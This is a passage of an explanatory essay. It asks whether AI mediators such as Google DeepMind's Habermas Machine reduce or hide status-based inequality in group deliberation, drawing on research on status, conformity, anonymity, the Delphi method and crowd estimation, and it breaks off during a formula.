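# AI-mediated deliberation and social status: do these tools reduce unequal influence or hide it?

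## How status shapes group discussion, and two claims about AI mediators

AI-mediated deliberation is discussion or consultation in which an AI system handles part of the communication between people. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, take opinions that people submit privately and draft a group statement that members can jointly endorse. Other systems moderate a live chat, pass on a dissenting view without naming the dissenter, map agreement from votes on short statements, or summarize thousands of comments. Researchers and governments have tried these tools on questions ranging from how to regulate ride-hailing to what rules a chatbot should follow.

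Much of the interest in AI mediators comes from the fact that members of a group rarely have equal influence. The inequality often follows status, which is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Status affects how much people speak, whether others believe them and whether others defer to them. Deference, conformity, dominance and competition for standing make up a group's status dynamics. An AI mediator might weaken these dynamics, or it might leave them unchanged and produce a pleasant text that hides them.

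### From a status cue to influence

Expectation states theory is the standard account of status in small groups. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States*, proposed an early version to explain a recurring finding from 1950s research. When members of a working group differ in rank, sex or occupation, the difference predicts who leads, often even when it has no bearing on the task. In three-man Air Force crews, for example, military rank shaped the discussion across four tasks, some of them far removed from an officer's work.

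The theory starts from the status characteristic, which is any attribute whose forms people value differently and connect with different expectations of performance. Reading ability is a specific status characteristic. Sex, race and occupation are diffuse ones, because people connect them with expectations of general competence as well as beliefs about particular skills.

Suppose a doctor and a cleaner sit on the jury in a burglary trial. Both want the right verdict and must reach it together, but neither knows how well the other weighs evidence, so they take occupation as a hint. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, call this a burden of proof process: people treat the difference as relevant unless somebody demonstrates that it is not. The doctor, who knows nothing special about burglary, therefore starts with an advantage that nobody decided to give.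 Other jurors look at the doctor more and ask the doctor more questions. The doctor makes more suggestions, which the others rate more highly, and disagreements tend to end the doctor's way. Having more chances to speak and a warmer reception makes the doctor look more competent, which confirms the original expectation. The expectation is stronger when the attribute is more closely linked to the task, so the doctor would have a larger advantage in a case about medical negligence.

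The three sociologists who wrote the 1965 paper later tested the argument on 180 Air Force sergeants, in an experiment that *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* describes. Sergeants formed low expectations of themselves when their partner was a commissioned officer and high ones when their partner was an airman, a lower rank. They thus behaved as leaders or followers depending on their partner. In their 1980 review, Berger and colleagues stress that these expectations belong to relations between people and not to the people themselves. They also hold that conditions in the situation may not activate the process, or may stop it.

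An AI mediator could keep this process from starting by hiding who is a doctor. However, the same review also gives a reason not to rely on hiding job titles. Robert Bales, a psychologist who studied groups of strangers equal in outside status, found that they too developed stable inequalities in who spoke, whose remarks others valued and who decided. In these groups the ranking developed during the conversation, rather than at once as it does when members differ in outside status.

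Jurors are supposed to deliberate as equals, so juries are a natural place to measure these effects. In the 1950s the Chicago Jury Project asked people from the jury rolls to deliberate on realistic mock trials, and Fred Strodtbeck and other researchers on the project found that upper-class men in high-status occupations participated most. Sex and occupation were also associated with influence and with who was chosen as foreman. The findings on women are less settled, and *Jury Research in America* cites conflicting results from an attempt to repeat the work with a criminal case.

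Evidence from real juries is more modest. *Representation through Participation* (2011) covers 2,189 jurors from 302 felony juries in four American courts, who rated their own participation on a scale from 1 to 7. Jurors with a high-school education or less rated themselves 0.23 points lower than jurors with postgraduate study. The gap between the highest and lowest income brackets was similar, though only marginally significant. Gender made no significant difference overall. Black jurors reported about 0.4 points more participation than white jurors, the opposite of what earlier small-group research would have predicted. These self-ratings are a weak measure of influence, since a juror who talked a lot may not have persuaded anyone.

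A group's decision rule can also affect how equally its members take part. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 five-person groups decide a question of income redistribution. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. They found a substantial gender gap in speaking and authority, which disappeared in groups with many women that decided by majority and in groups with few women that had to be unanimous.

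The strongest evidence that status effects can be small comes from Deliberative Polls. These events bring together a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and alternate lightly moderated small-group discussion with sessions in which experts answer questions. Participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire before and after. With attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, one can measure domination in a group as

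D = R × (M₂ − M₁),

where M₁ and M₂ are the group's average attitude before and after discussion. R is +1 if the socially advantaged members start above the group average and −1 if they start below it. A positive D means that the group moved towards the advantaged.

Across 21 such polls, with 372 small groups and 2,601 combinations of group and issue, the average D was 0.008 for gender, −0.013 for education and practically zero for income. Groups moved towards the advantaged slightly less than half the time. People did change their minds, though, and the average person moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. Argument may account for some of that movement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a more recent analysis, links opinion change in deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments.

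These results suggest that careful design with human moderators can bring domination of private opinion close to zero, so an AI mediator that does the same would only match existing practice. But participants in the polls answer separately and do not have to write a joint text. D does not measure speaking time or whose wording would have prevailed in a joint text.

### Conformity and moral grandstanding

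Status is one reason people go along with others, and being outnumbered is another. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In the experiment, each student sat among actors who posed as fellow students of no higher rank and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 students went along with them on about 37 per cent of those rounds, though roughly a quarter of the students never did.

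Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some had decided that the group must be right, while others had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. The second reaction is compliance, which means agreeing in public while disagreeing in private, as opposed to acceptance, a real change of mind. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Herbert Kelman to describe compliance as immediate and usually temporary, a way to avoid repercussions or gain rewards. The pressure to comply is strongest for a minority, which here means people who hold the less common opinion in a group, whatever their demographic background.

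An open vote doesn't show whether people accept a decision or are only complying with it. To find out, someone has to ask them privately before and after the discussion. A mediator that collects opinions in private removes much of the pressure at the start, but the pressure can return when members see a finished text and have to say whether they endorse it.

Conformity pulls people together, but competition for status can drive them apart, particularly when the subject is moral. *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), by the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, uses that term for moral talk intended largely to make the speaker look morally impressive. It describes typical forms such as piling on to a criticism that others have already made, inventing moral problems, and making ever stronger claims to outdo the previous speaker. When speakers compete this way, a moderate position can look like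 a lack of concern. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (2019), by Joshua Grubbs and colleagues, developed a questionnaire for the motive that separates a wish for admiration from a wish to shame or dominate opponents. People who scored higher on grandstanding tended to report more conflict with others over moral and political issues, but this correlation between self-reports does not establish that grandstanding causes the conflict.

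If the audience is the reward, removing it should weaken the motive. This is another reason to expect some benefit from private submission to an AI, and a number of experiments on anonymity have tested the general idea without AI.

### Opinions that status has already shaped

The effects described so far arise during discussion, and a mediator could in principle interrupt them. But status also shapes the views people hold before they arrive. Someone may hold a view because it earned them respect at school, at work or among friends, and will write it down sincerely even when nobody is watching.

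Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, stated this worry in a 2021 post called "Morality is Scary". Dai argued that many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the right values, picture people as unsure about morality and willing to reason their way to better views. Dai thought this described moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but few others. Dai drew a different picture from *The Status Game*, a book by the journalist Will Storr, in which moral conduct is largely a way to earn standing within one's group. Turner (2021), in *How to win the virtue game*, reports Storr's argument that the pursuit of status has no end point and that people who have plenty of status usually want more.

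In a later forum comment, Wei Dai called morality "in large part a status game" and added that people have a reason to keep quiet about this, since admitting to such a motive lowers their status. A group may therefore find it hard to correct for status motives by discussing them.

Suppose a company tries to align a chatbot with public moral views by asking a thousand people what it should refuse to do, and it keeps every answer private and weights them equally. No participant dominates another, but the resulting rules still contain whatever moral opinions the participants' social circles happened to reward, and the chatbot then applies those rules in a very large number of conversations. Good deliberation might filter such opinions out. Wei Dai doubts it, arguing that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect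 well on their values, and that AI is likely to make things worse or not improve them enough.

One objection to Dai's claim is that "status" can easily be used to explain any opinion after the fact. Expectation states theory is less exposed to this objection because it specifies the groups to which it applies and predicts who will defer to whom, but a claim about where a person's moral convictions came from is much harder to test. An opinion that earns esteem may also be correct. People admire honesty, for example, in part because it is useful to everyone else. And participants in Deliberative Polls do change their views without drifting towards those of the advantaged, which suggests that reasons have some influence apart from status, although those polls concern policies and seldom reach a person's basic values. Even so, treating opinions fairly within a process does not make the opinions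 themselves independent of status, which is a narrower claim than Dai's but still an important one.

### The dampening claim and the laundering claim

Dampening occurs when mediation makes a person's influence depend less on status than it would in the same discussion without mediation. There are good reasons to expect this from AI. A mediator can withhold names and job titles, so that members have no status cues from which to form the expectations that give some people more influence. It can collect everyone's opinion at once, so that nobody interrupts or has to speak after the most confident person. When members submit their opinions privately, dissenters don't have to face a majority, and nobody has an audience to grandstand for. The mediator can then look for a text that all members find acceptable, including those who would have stayed silent.

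Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add an argument about scale. Town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. Citizens' assemblies do better, but they typically seat only 50 to 200 people, and trained facilitators are expensive. Language models can help people express a position, translate between participants and sort thousands of contributions, at a small additional cost per person. On this view, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator is often no deliberation for most of the public, or an online forum where a few accounts write most of the posts.

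Laundering means that influence stays unequal, but the output passes for the group's own and readers can no longer see the inequality in it. The argument for expecting this is equally serious. Even when job titles are removed, people with more education and practice will often submit longer and clearer texts, which give a model more to work with. The model can also skew the output. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour these tools, concede that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented both in the text models train on and in the summaries they write. The convener, the person or body that sets up the consultation, also influences the output by choosing the question and usually the model's instructions.

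In an ordinary meeting, participants can see a surgeon interrupt a cleaner and can complain about it. After AI mediation, they may see only a fluent paragraph that begins with "we". High approval for the paragraph does not show that members had equal influence, because those who approve it may never have seen what the others wrote and so cannot know what the mediator left out. If the laundering claim is right, an AI mediator can make a group calmer and more satisfied while making its inequality harder to challenge.

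Both claims can be true of the same tool. For example, it might halve the influence of occupation and hide the rest.

Blandness is a different failure, in which people agree on a text because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. A group that is bitterly divided over how to pay for good schools may fully support a statement that everyone should have access to them. Nobody's view has prevailed, so the statement doesn't necessarily hide unequal influence, though it is of little use. But vague wording can also hide the fact that one side has prevailed, if it frames the choice as that side does.

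### Four questions, and an invented committee

To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know who contributes, whose views reach the output, who changes position, and whether a reader can trace any of this. In an invented example, a charity committee of five has £10,000 to divide between a local food bank and a hospital abroad. Each member privately writes down how much the hospital should get. They talk for thirty minutes, without AI, and then vote openly and unanimously to give the hospital £8,000. Afterwards, each member privately writes down a figure again.

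| Member | Private figure before | Minutes spoken | Private figure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | £9,000 | 12 | £9,000 |
| Lawyer | £8,000 | 9 | £8,000 |
| Student | £4,000 | 2 | £4,000 |
| Driver | £3,000 | 3 | £6,000 |
| Nursery assistant | £2,000 | 4 | £2,000 |

Speaking time is one measure of who contributes, and the surgeon and the lawyer took 21 of the 30 minutes. For a written consultation, one would count words or votes instead, and also check who never took part.

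We can see whose views reach the output by comparing the decision with the members' private figures. Before the meeting, those figures averaged £5,200, and three of the five members wanted most of the money to go to the food bank, but the committee adopted the lawyer's figure.

The driver's position moved by £3,000, which is at least partly acceptance. The student and the nursery assistant did not change their positions but voted for £8,000 anyway, which is compliance. The committee's average rose to £5,800, so D is 0.06 if we count the surgeon and the lawyer as the advantaged members. That is well above the averages in the Deliberative Polls, but it still understates the inequality, most of which appeared in the vote rather than in changes of position.

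As for tracing, the minutes record a unanimous decision, so an outsider who reads them would learn nothing about the other three columns. Meetings without AI can also launder influence, so it would be unfair to compare an AI mediator with an imaginary meeting in which everyone speaks equally and the record is complete.

The five members could instead send their reasons privately to an AI that drafts a statement. It might write, blandly, that the committee cares about people in need and wants to spend its money carefully. All five would sign, and the £10,000 would remain unspent. It might instead write that the committee, having heard every member, wants each pound to do the most good and will therefore give the hospital £8,000. If the model took that test from the surgeon's long, well-argued submission and dropped the driver's two lines, the statement would launder the surgeon's influence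 more thoroughly than the minutes did, because nobody saw the surgeon talk. A third possible statement is that three members put the food bank first, two preferred the hospital, and all five could accept an even split. That result depends much less on who is a surgeon than the meeting's did, and a reader can see where the members differed.

The even split also has a limit, because social influence can affect the figures people write in private. Perhaps the student wrote £4,000 rather than £2,000 because their friends admire people who give abroad. That influence would then affect the statement, and no record of the process would show it.

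## What happened when earlier methods hid who was speaking

Most AI mediators collect opinions privately or let people take part under pseudonyms. Either practice could make a group more equal even without AI. Since the 1950s, researchers have used questionnaires, partitions and e-mail to hide speakers from one another, and their results suggest how much of a mediated group's success is due to the AI.

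### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, a research organization that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method to get better estimates from experts. In the first trial, described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The aim was to get the most reliable consensus a group of experts could give, according to *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963).

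In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967; the same Helmer, under a fuller surname) uses four questionnaires. In the first, each expert privately estimates a figure. The organizers then send everyone the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to change or defend their answer. The other experts read these defences without learning who wrote them, and can criticize them. Everyone then revises again, and the organizers take a statistic of the final answers, such as the median, as the group's view.

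Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, listed three faults of face-to-face discussion that the procedure was meant to remove. The person who talks most has a large influence on the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves personal interests and has no bearing on the problem. Groups also put pressure on people to conform. To test the method, RAND asked 14 groups of students, each with 11 to 30 members, roughly 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, discussion made the group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

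The method had critics inside RAND too. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, described the convergence of estimates as usually pronounced, but that convergence is hard to interpret. Nobody could check the bomb estimate against a true answer, so the narrower range may reflect better reasoning or only a wish to stop arguing. The procedure also treats people unequally, because only those whose estimates fall outside the middle half have to explain themselves. An expert tired of writing defences can avoid them by moving an estimate into that range. Delphi therefore removes the dominant speaker but keeps some of the pressure on people in the minority.

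The Delphi method leaves a good record because the organizers hold every answer from every round, but others may not see that record. Dalkey saw it as an advantage that one representative opinion replaces the experts' conflicting ones, though he left open in a footnote whether a decision maker should look at the full distribution of answers instead.

### Conformity behind a partition

Delphi changes several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. A conformity experiment from the mid-1950s comes closer. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard named two reasons people follow a majority, both of which had also come up in Asch's interviews. Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence is treating their judgment as evidence about the facts. Anonymity should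 weaken normative influence but leave informational influence largely intact, since a majority's judgment is equally good evidence when nobody is watching.

One experiment repeated Asch's line-matching task with 101 students at New York University. Each student made 36 judgments, and on 24 of them three other people all gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the three were actors. In the anonymous version, every student was Subject 3 and sat behind partitions, pressing buttons to answer. Lights on a panel showed what Subjects 1, 2 and 4 had supposedly chosen, but an accomplice controlled them.

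| Condition | Own answer written down first? | Average conforming errors, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | No | 7.08 |
| Face to face | On unsigned paper | 1.67 |
| Anonymous | No | 5.92 |
| Anonymous | On an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous | On unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, with a team prize | No | 12.47 |

Anonymity cut the errors by about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard thought the effect would have been larger if every student had understood that the others could not identify them. But people who judge such lines alone make less than one error on average, so most of the conformity remained even when students were anonymous. Informational influence is a natural explanation for it.

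Writing an answer down first made far more difference than anonymity. Students who wrote theirs on paper and then faced the actors averaged 1.67 errors, compared with 5.92 for anonymous students who wrote nothing. The erasable pad helped less than paper, and Deutsch and Gerard thought this was because students treated ink as something other people might read. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but the gap is wide. Any AI mediator that begins by asking people to write down their opinions provides this benefit before the model does anything.

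The team prize had the opposite effect. Deutsch and Gerard told students that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The students were as anonymous as before and had more reason to be accurate, yet they made over twice as many errors. Seven of the 15 said afterwards, without prompting, that they had felt obliged to the other members, while nobody in the condition without a prize said so.

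The social psychologists Russell Spears and Martin Lea later argued that anonymity can strengthen conformity, which would explain this result. In their account, people who cannot see one another lose sight of how they differ. This frees them from the group if they are thinking of themselves as individuals. But if they are thinking of themselves as group members, they see mainly what they share and follow the group's norm more closely than they would face to face.

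The prize is weak evidence for the argument, because it gave students a shared interest as well as a shared identity. *Group Membership and Social Influence* (Barnum and Markovsky, 2007) supports one of the argument's premises, with an experiment in which members of a person's own group had more influence than outsiders did. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* suggests that shared identity does not always spoil anonymous exchange. It tested whether people become less accurate when they exchange estimates only with members of their own political party, and found that the crowd's accuracy was robust to partisan bias. But those questions had correct answers, and a group's norms probably matter more when there is none. An AI mediator makes group membership salient when it tells people they are a group, asks them to find common ground and returns a text beginning with "we".

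### E-mail, and whether people know who is who

Conforming to a majority of equals differs from deferring to a superior. In the 1980s, people hoped that communicating by text over computer networks would reduce deference too, because text hides dress, manner and tone of voice. Later researchers trace this idea, called the equalization hypothesis, to Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984).

The first experimental test supported the idea that e-mail makes influence more equal. In *The Equalization Phenomenon*, Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) had groups of one high-status and three low-status members make comparable decisions in meetings and by e-mail. In the meetings, the high-status member dominated, particularly when that person's expertise was relevant. The high-status member was also more often the "first advocate", the first person to argue for a particular decision, and first advocates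 had more influence than people who spoke up later. By e-mail, where all four members could write at once instead of taking turns, participation was more equal. To the researchers' surprise, low-status members also shared the role of first advocate, which made influence more equal too.

In *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993), Weisband, Schneider and Connolly expected low-status members of three-person groups to participate more equally and have more influence by computer than face to face, but found neither. They then ran three more experiments, reported in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), and status differences persisted in both media. They concluded that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium. Their 1993 paper suggests that text may even magnify a label when members know it, perhaps because they have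 little other information about each other.

Whether members knew one another's status may not by itself explain why e-mail equalized some groups and not others. Dubrovsky's groups also met in person, so at least some of them probably knew who was who before they used e-mail. Those groups were also larger, with three low-status members who could support one another. A safer reading is that text can loosen the link between status and speaking first, but that people who know one another's status will often still defer. An AI mediator should therefore do better if it withholds job titles than if it only moves the conversation into text.

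### Seeing other people's answers

People influence one another once they see what others think, even with no labels, conversation or audience. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* with 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and estimated quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the group's average answer, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither.

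The results are easiest to follow through an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average, and individual error is their average squared distance from the truth. Suppose three people guess how many coins are in a jar that holds 100, and say 70, 110 and 150. Their average is 110, so the collective error is 100. Diversity is about 1,067 and individual error about 1,167. They then see one another's guesses and change their own to 105, 110 and 115. Diversity drops to about 17 and individual error to about 117, but the collective error is still 100. The guesses are closer to the truth on average, but the group's average is no more accurate. The true number now lies outside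 the range of guesses, so an outsider who saw the three answers would be confident in a wrong estimate.

Similarly, when students in Zurich saw other people's estimates, their own converged strongly, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues calculated both convergence and error on the logarithms of the estimates because a few people guessed absurdly high. The correct answer ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

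Joshua Becker and other network researchers replied that the outcome depends on how influence is distributed. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment that *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes in more detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40. Everyone made an estimate, saw the average estimate of the people connected to them, and revised twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, but the error of the group's median also fell by 12 per cent and that of its mean by 10 per cent. People who had started further from the truth revised more, so the average moved towards the estimates of the more accurate people. In a control group, where people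 revised without seeing anyone else's answers, the accuracy of the mean and median did not change significantly.

In other networks, one person, picked at random, had far more connections than anyone else, and the group's estimates moved towards that person's. When that person's estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, the mean's error fell by 43 per cent, and when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19 per cent. The published abstract describes centralized groups as more likely to increase in error, but the dissertation reports no reliable change in error on average.

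Participants did not know the shape of their network. They saw a number that appeared to represent their peers' opinion, but in the centralized networks much of it could come from one stranger. One person's influence could therefore pass for the group's opinion, even though status played no part. An AI mediator that sends everyone the same draft is similarly central. If the draft relies heavily on one person's submission, it pulls the whole group towards that person's view at once.

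A larger experiment weakens the optimistic half of the reply. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, assigned 4,000 anonymous strangers to groups of 20, which either chatted for three minutes or exchanged only numbers, as in the Delphi method. The average became more accurate in 54 of the 100 chat groups and 45 of the 100 number groups, neither distinguishable from chance. Chat groups were significantly more likely to improve if their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the average as the true answer. Talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05), so in effect a person with no special knowledge steered the group.

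Starting opinions therefore matter. If the talkative person is no better informed than anyone else, the chance that they push the group towards the right answer equals the share of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the group average as that answer. Chat improved accuracy in 69 per cent of groups where that share was above half, and in 40 per cent where it was below. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data from 2,885 people and likewise found that the effect of a centralized network depends on the estimates people start with.

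### Which status cues survive an AI mediator

An AI mediator that collects unnamed written opinions in private hides faces, voices and dress as well as job titles. A group chat under pseudonyms hides less, because members can still see who writes most. In Becker's study, strangers gave that person influence within three minutes.

Other cues survive in the writing. A surgeon may mention "my patients", and vocabulary, spelling and length hint at a person's education. Confidence also shows. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues showed people other participants' answers to factual questions, along with how sure those participants were. They found that one highly confident person could draw the opinions of others.

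An AI mediator could rewrite every contribution in the same tone, which would hide most signs of how confident each person was. That would also discard information, because confidence is sometimes justified. In the RAND experiments, participants' combined ratings of their own competence gave a meaningful estimate of how accurate the group's answer was.

When an AI drafts a statement from private opinions, the other members may never see these cues, but the model still processes them. The older experiments cannot show whether it then favours fluent writers, as the laundering claim predicts, because they used averages or medians, which do not depend on how well somebody writes.

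Earlier methods that hid who was speaking suggest what to compare an AI mediator with. Suppose the charity committee sends its opinions privately to an AI and reaches a more equal decision than it did in its meeting. Other changes could explain the result, because the members also wrote down their views before hearing anyone else's, didn't see one another's job titles, and perhaps had an extra chance to revise. A fair control group would do all of these things for the same length of time, but would receive the five opinions unedited, or a human's summary of them, instead of the AI's draft. An unmediated comparison group, such as the one in the Habermas Machine study, can isolate the model's contribution only as far as it matches the mediated group on these points.

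The control group also needs to be described as a team in the same way, because a team prize changed how Deutsch and Gerard's students answered. It needs the same expectations about who will read its answers, too. In Zurich, first estimates seemed to vary less among students who were about to share them, even before anyone had seen another student's answer. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that these students may have felt uneasy about standing out. If so, telling people that their views will be circulated can change the private opinions that a study uses as its baseline.

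## The Habermas Machine: private opinions turned into a group statement

The organizers of a Delphi study can send back a median because their experts are estimating a number. Opinions on whether to lower the voting age have no median, so a mediator who wants to return a single answer has to write it. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write such answers. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes the system and tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

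The Habermas Machine's developers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. The system uses caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text meant to be acceptable to all. Group members never talk to one another or read one another's opinions.

### From five opinions to one text

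Groups had up to five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. Before and after the session, everyone privately rated their position on each question. The discussion of a question went like this:

1. Each member takes five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, going by what that member wrote.
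4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and their votes pick one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts again from the opinions, the critiques and the chosen statement, and the members rank the new versions.
7. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

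The members knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

The reward model allows the system to hold a vote on 16 drafts without asking anyone to read them. For each member, it gives every draft a score r, and it assumes that

P(member prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

A draft that scores 2 therefore has a 73 per cent chance of ranking above one that scores 1. Tessler and colleagues trained this model on rankings by earlier participants, and trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated high in quality. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Both models learned from what participants liked, so they would learn to record a disagreement only if participants favoured texts that did so.

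The elections use the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose the system gave the charity committee only three drafts: hospital first, food bank first, and an even split. The surgeon and the lawyer rank the hospital draft first and the food bank draft last. The driver and the nursery assistant do the reverse. The student ranks the even split first and the hospital draft last. The even split wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two.

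Google DeepMind, as the convener, also chose what people talked about. Its researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more in the same style, and screened out those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this takes the agenda away from participants, and that the wording of the questions matters. One of the sample questions asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", which suggests that these taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges, though, that a group could bring its own question to the machine.

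The Habermas Machine's two models are both versions of Chinchilla, an old language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters and the reward model only 1.4 billion. Newer models write far better, but they aren't necessarily better mediators. Tessler and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, with instructions but no special training. According to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong forum summary that draws on the article's supplement, Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model did. These predictions matter because the system uses them to simulate an election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the developers tested the system with parts removed, the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement.

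### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues first compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained but not professional, and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

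The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less like the personal opinion of whoever wrote them. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Sounding less like one person's opinion is an advantage for a mediator, but it could also make unequal influence harder to notice.

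Three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, went through the full procedure and preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a revision simply because they worked for it, so another 50 groups wrote critiques and then ranked statements that used the critiques alongside statements that ignored them. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher. The critiques members write in the second round therefore change the text in ways they approve of.

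The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided, using the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In the first set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

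Members gave these ratings privately, so they had no need to pretend to agree in front of others. Acceptance therefore describes their response better than compliance, although some may have wanted to please the researchers. But in surveys after each round, people said that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30 per cent of cases, and that it had not changed in 60 per cent. Even so, in two thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Some people seem to have adopted the group's wording without feeling that they had changed their mind.

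Another 75 groups served as a control. They also wrote private opinions, but then read and rated one another's opinions instead of a group statement. Their agreement fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is close to the fair comparison that the older anonymity experiments showed was needed, since people in both conditions wrote their views down first and never met face to face. But the control groups wrote no critiques, so they had one less chance to reconsider, and they never judged a statement written on behalf of the whole group. The eight-point rise in the other groups could therefore come from the machine's drafting, the extra round or the experience of reading a statement written as "we".

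None of the groups held an ordinary discussion in which people could see who was a doctor and who was a cleaner, so the experiments cannot show that the machine makes influence depend less on status than a meeting would. The argument that it does is based on the machine's design and on earlier findings about anonymity.

To see whether the results held for a more representative public, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This virtual citizens' assembly met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and, unlike most citizens' assemblies, heard no experts. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some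 evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

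### How much of the minority's view reaches the statement

About 77 per cent of the 1,047 rounds in the three main sets of groups began with members on both sides. Tessler and colleagues measured how far each side's opinions entered the group statement with a model that turns a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they took two short texts, one in favour of a position (higher taxes, say) and one against it, and drew a line between them. Each opinion or statement got a score for where it fell along that line.

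They treated the score of a group statement, s, as a weighted average of the members' scores,

s = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅,

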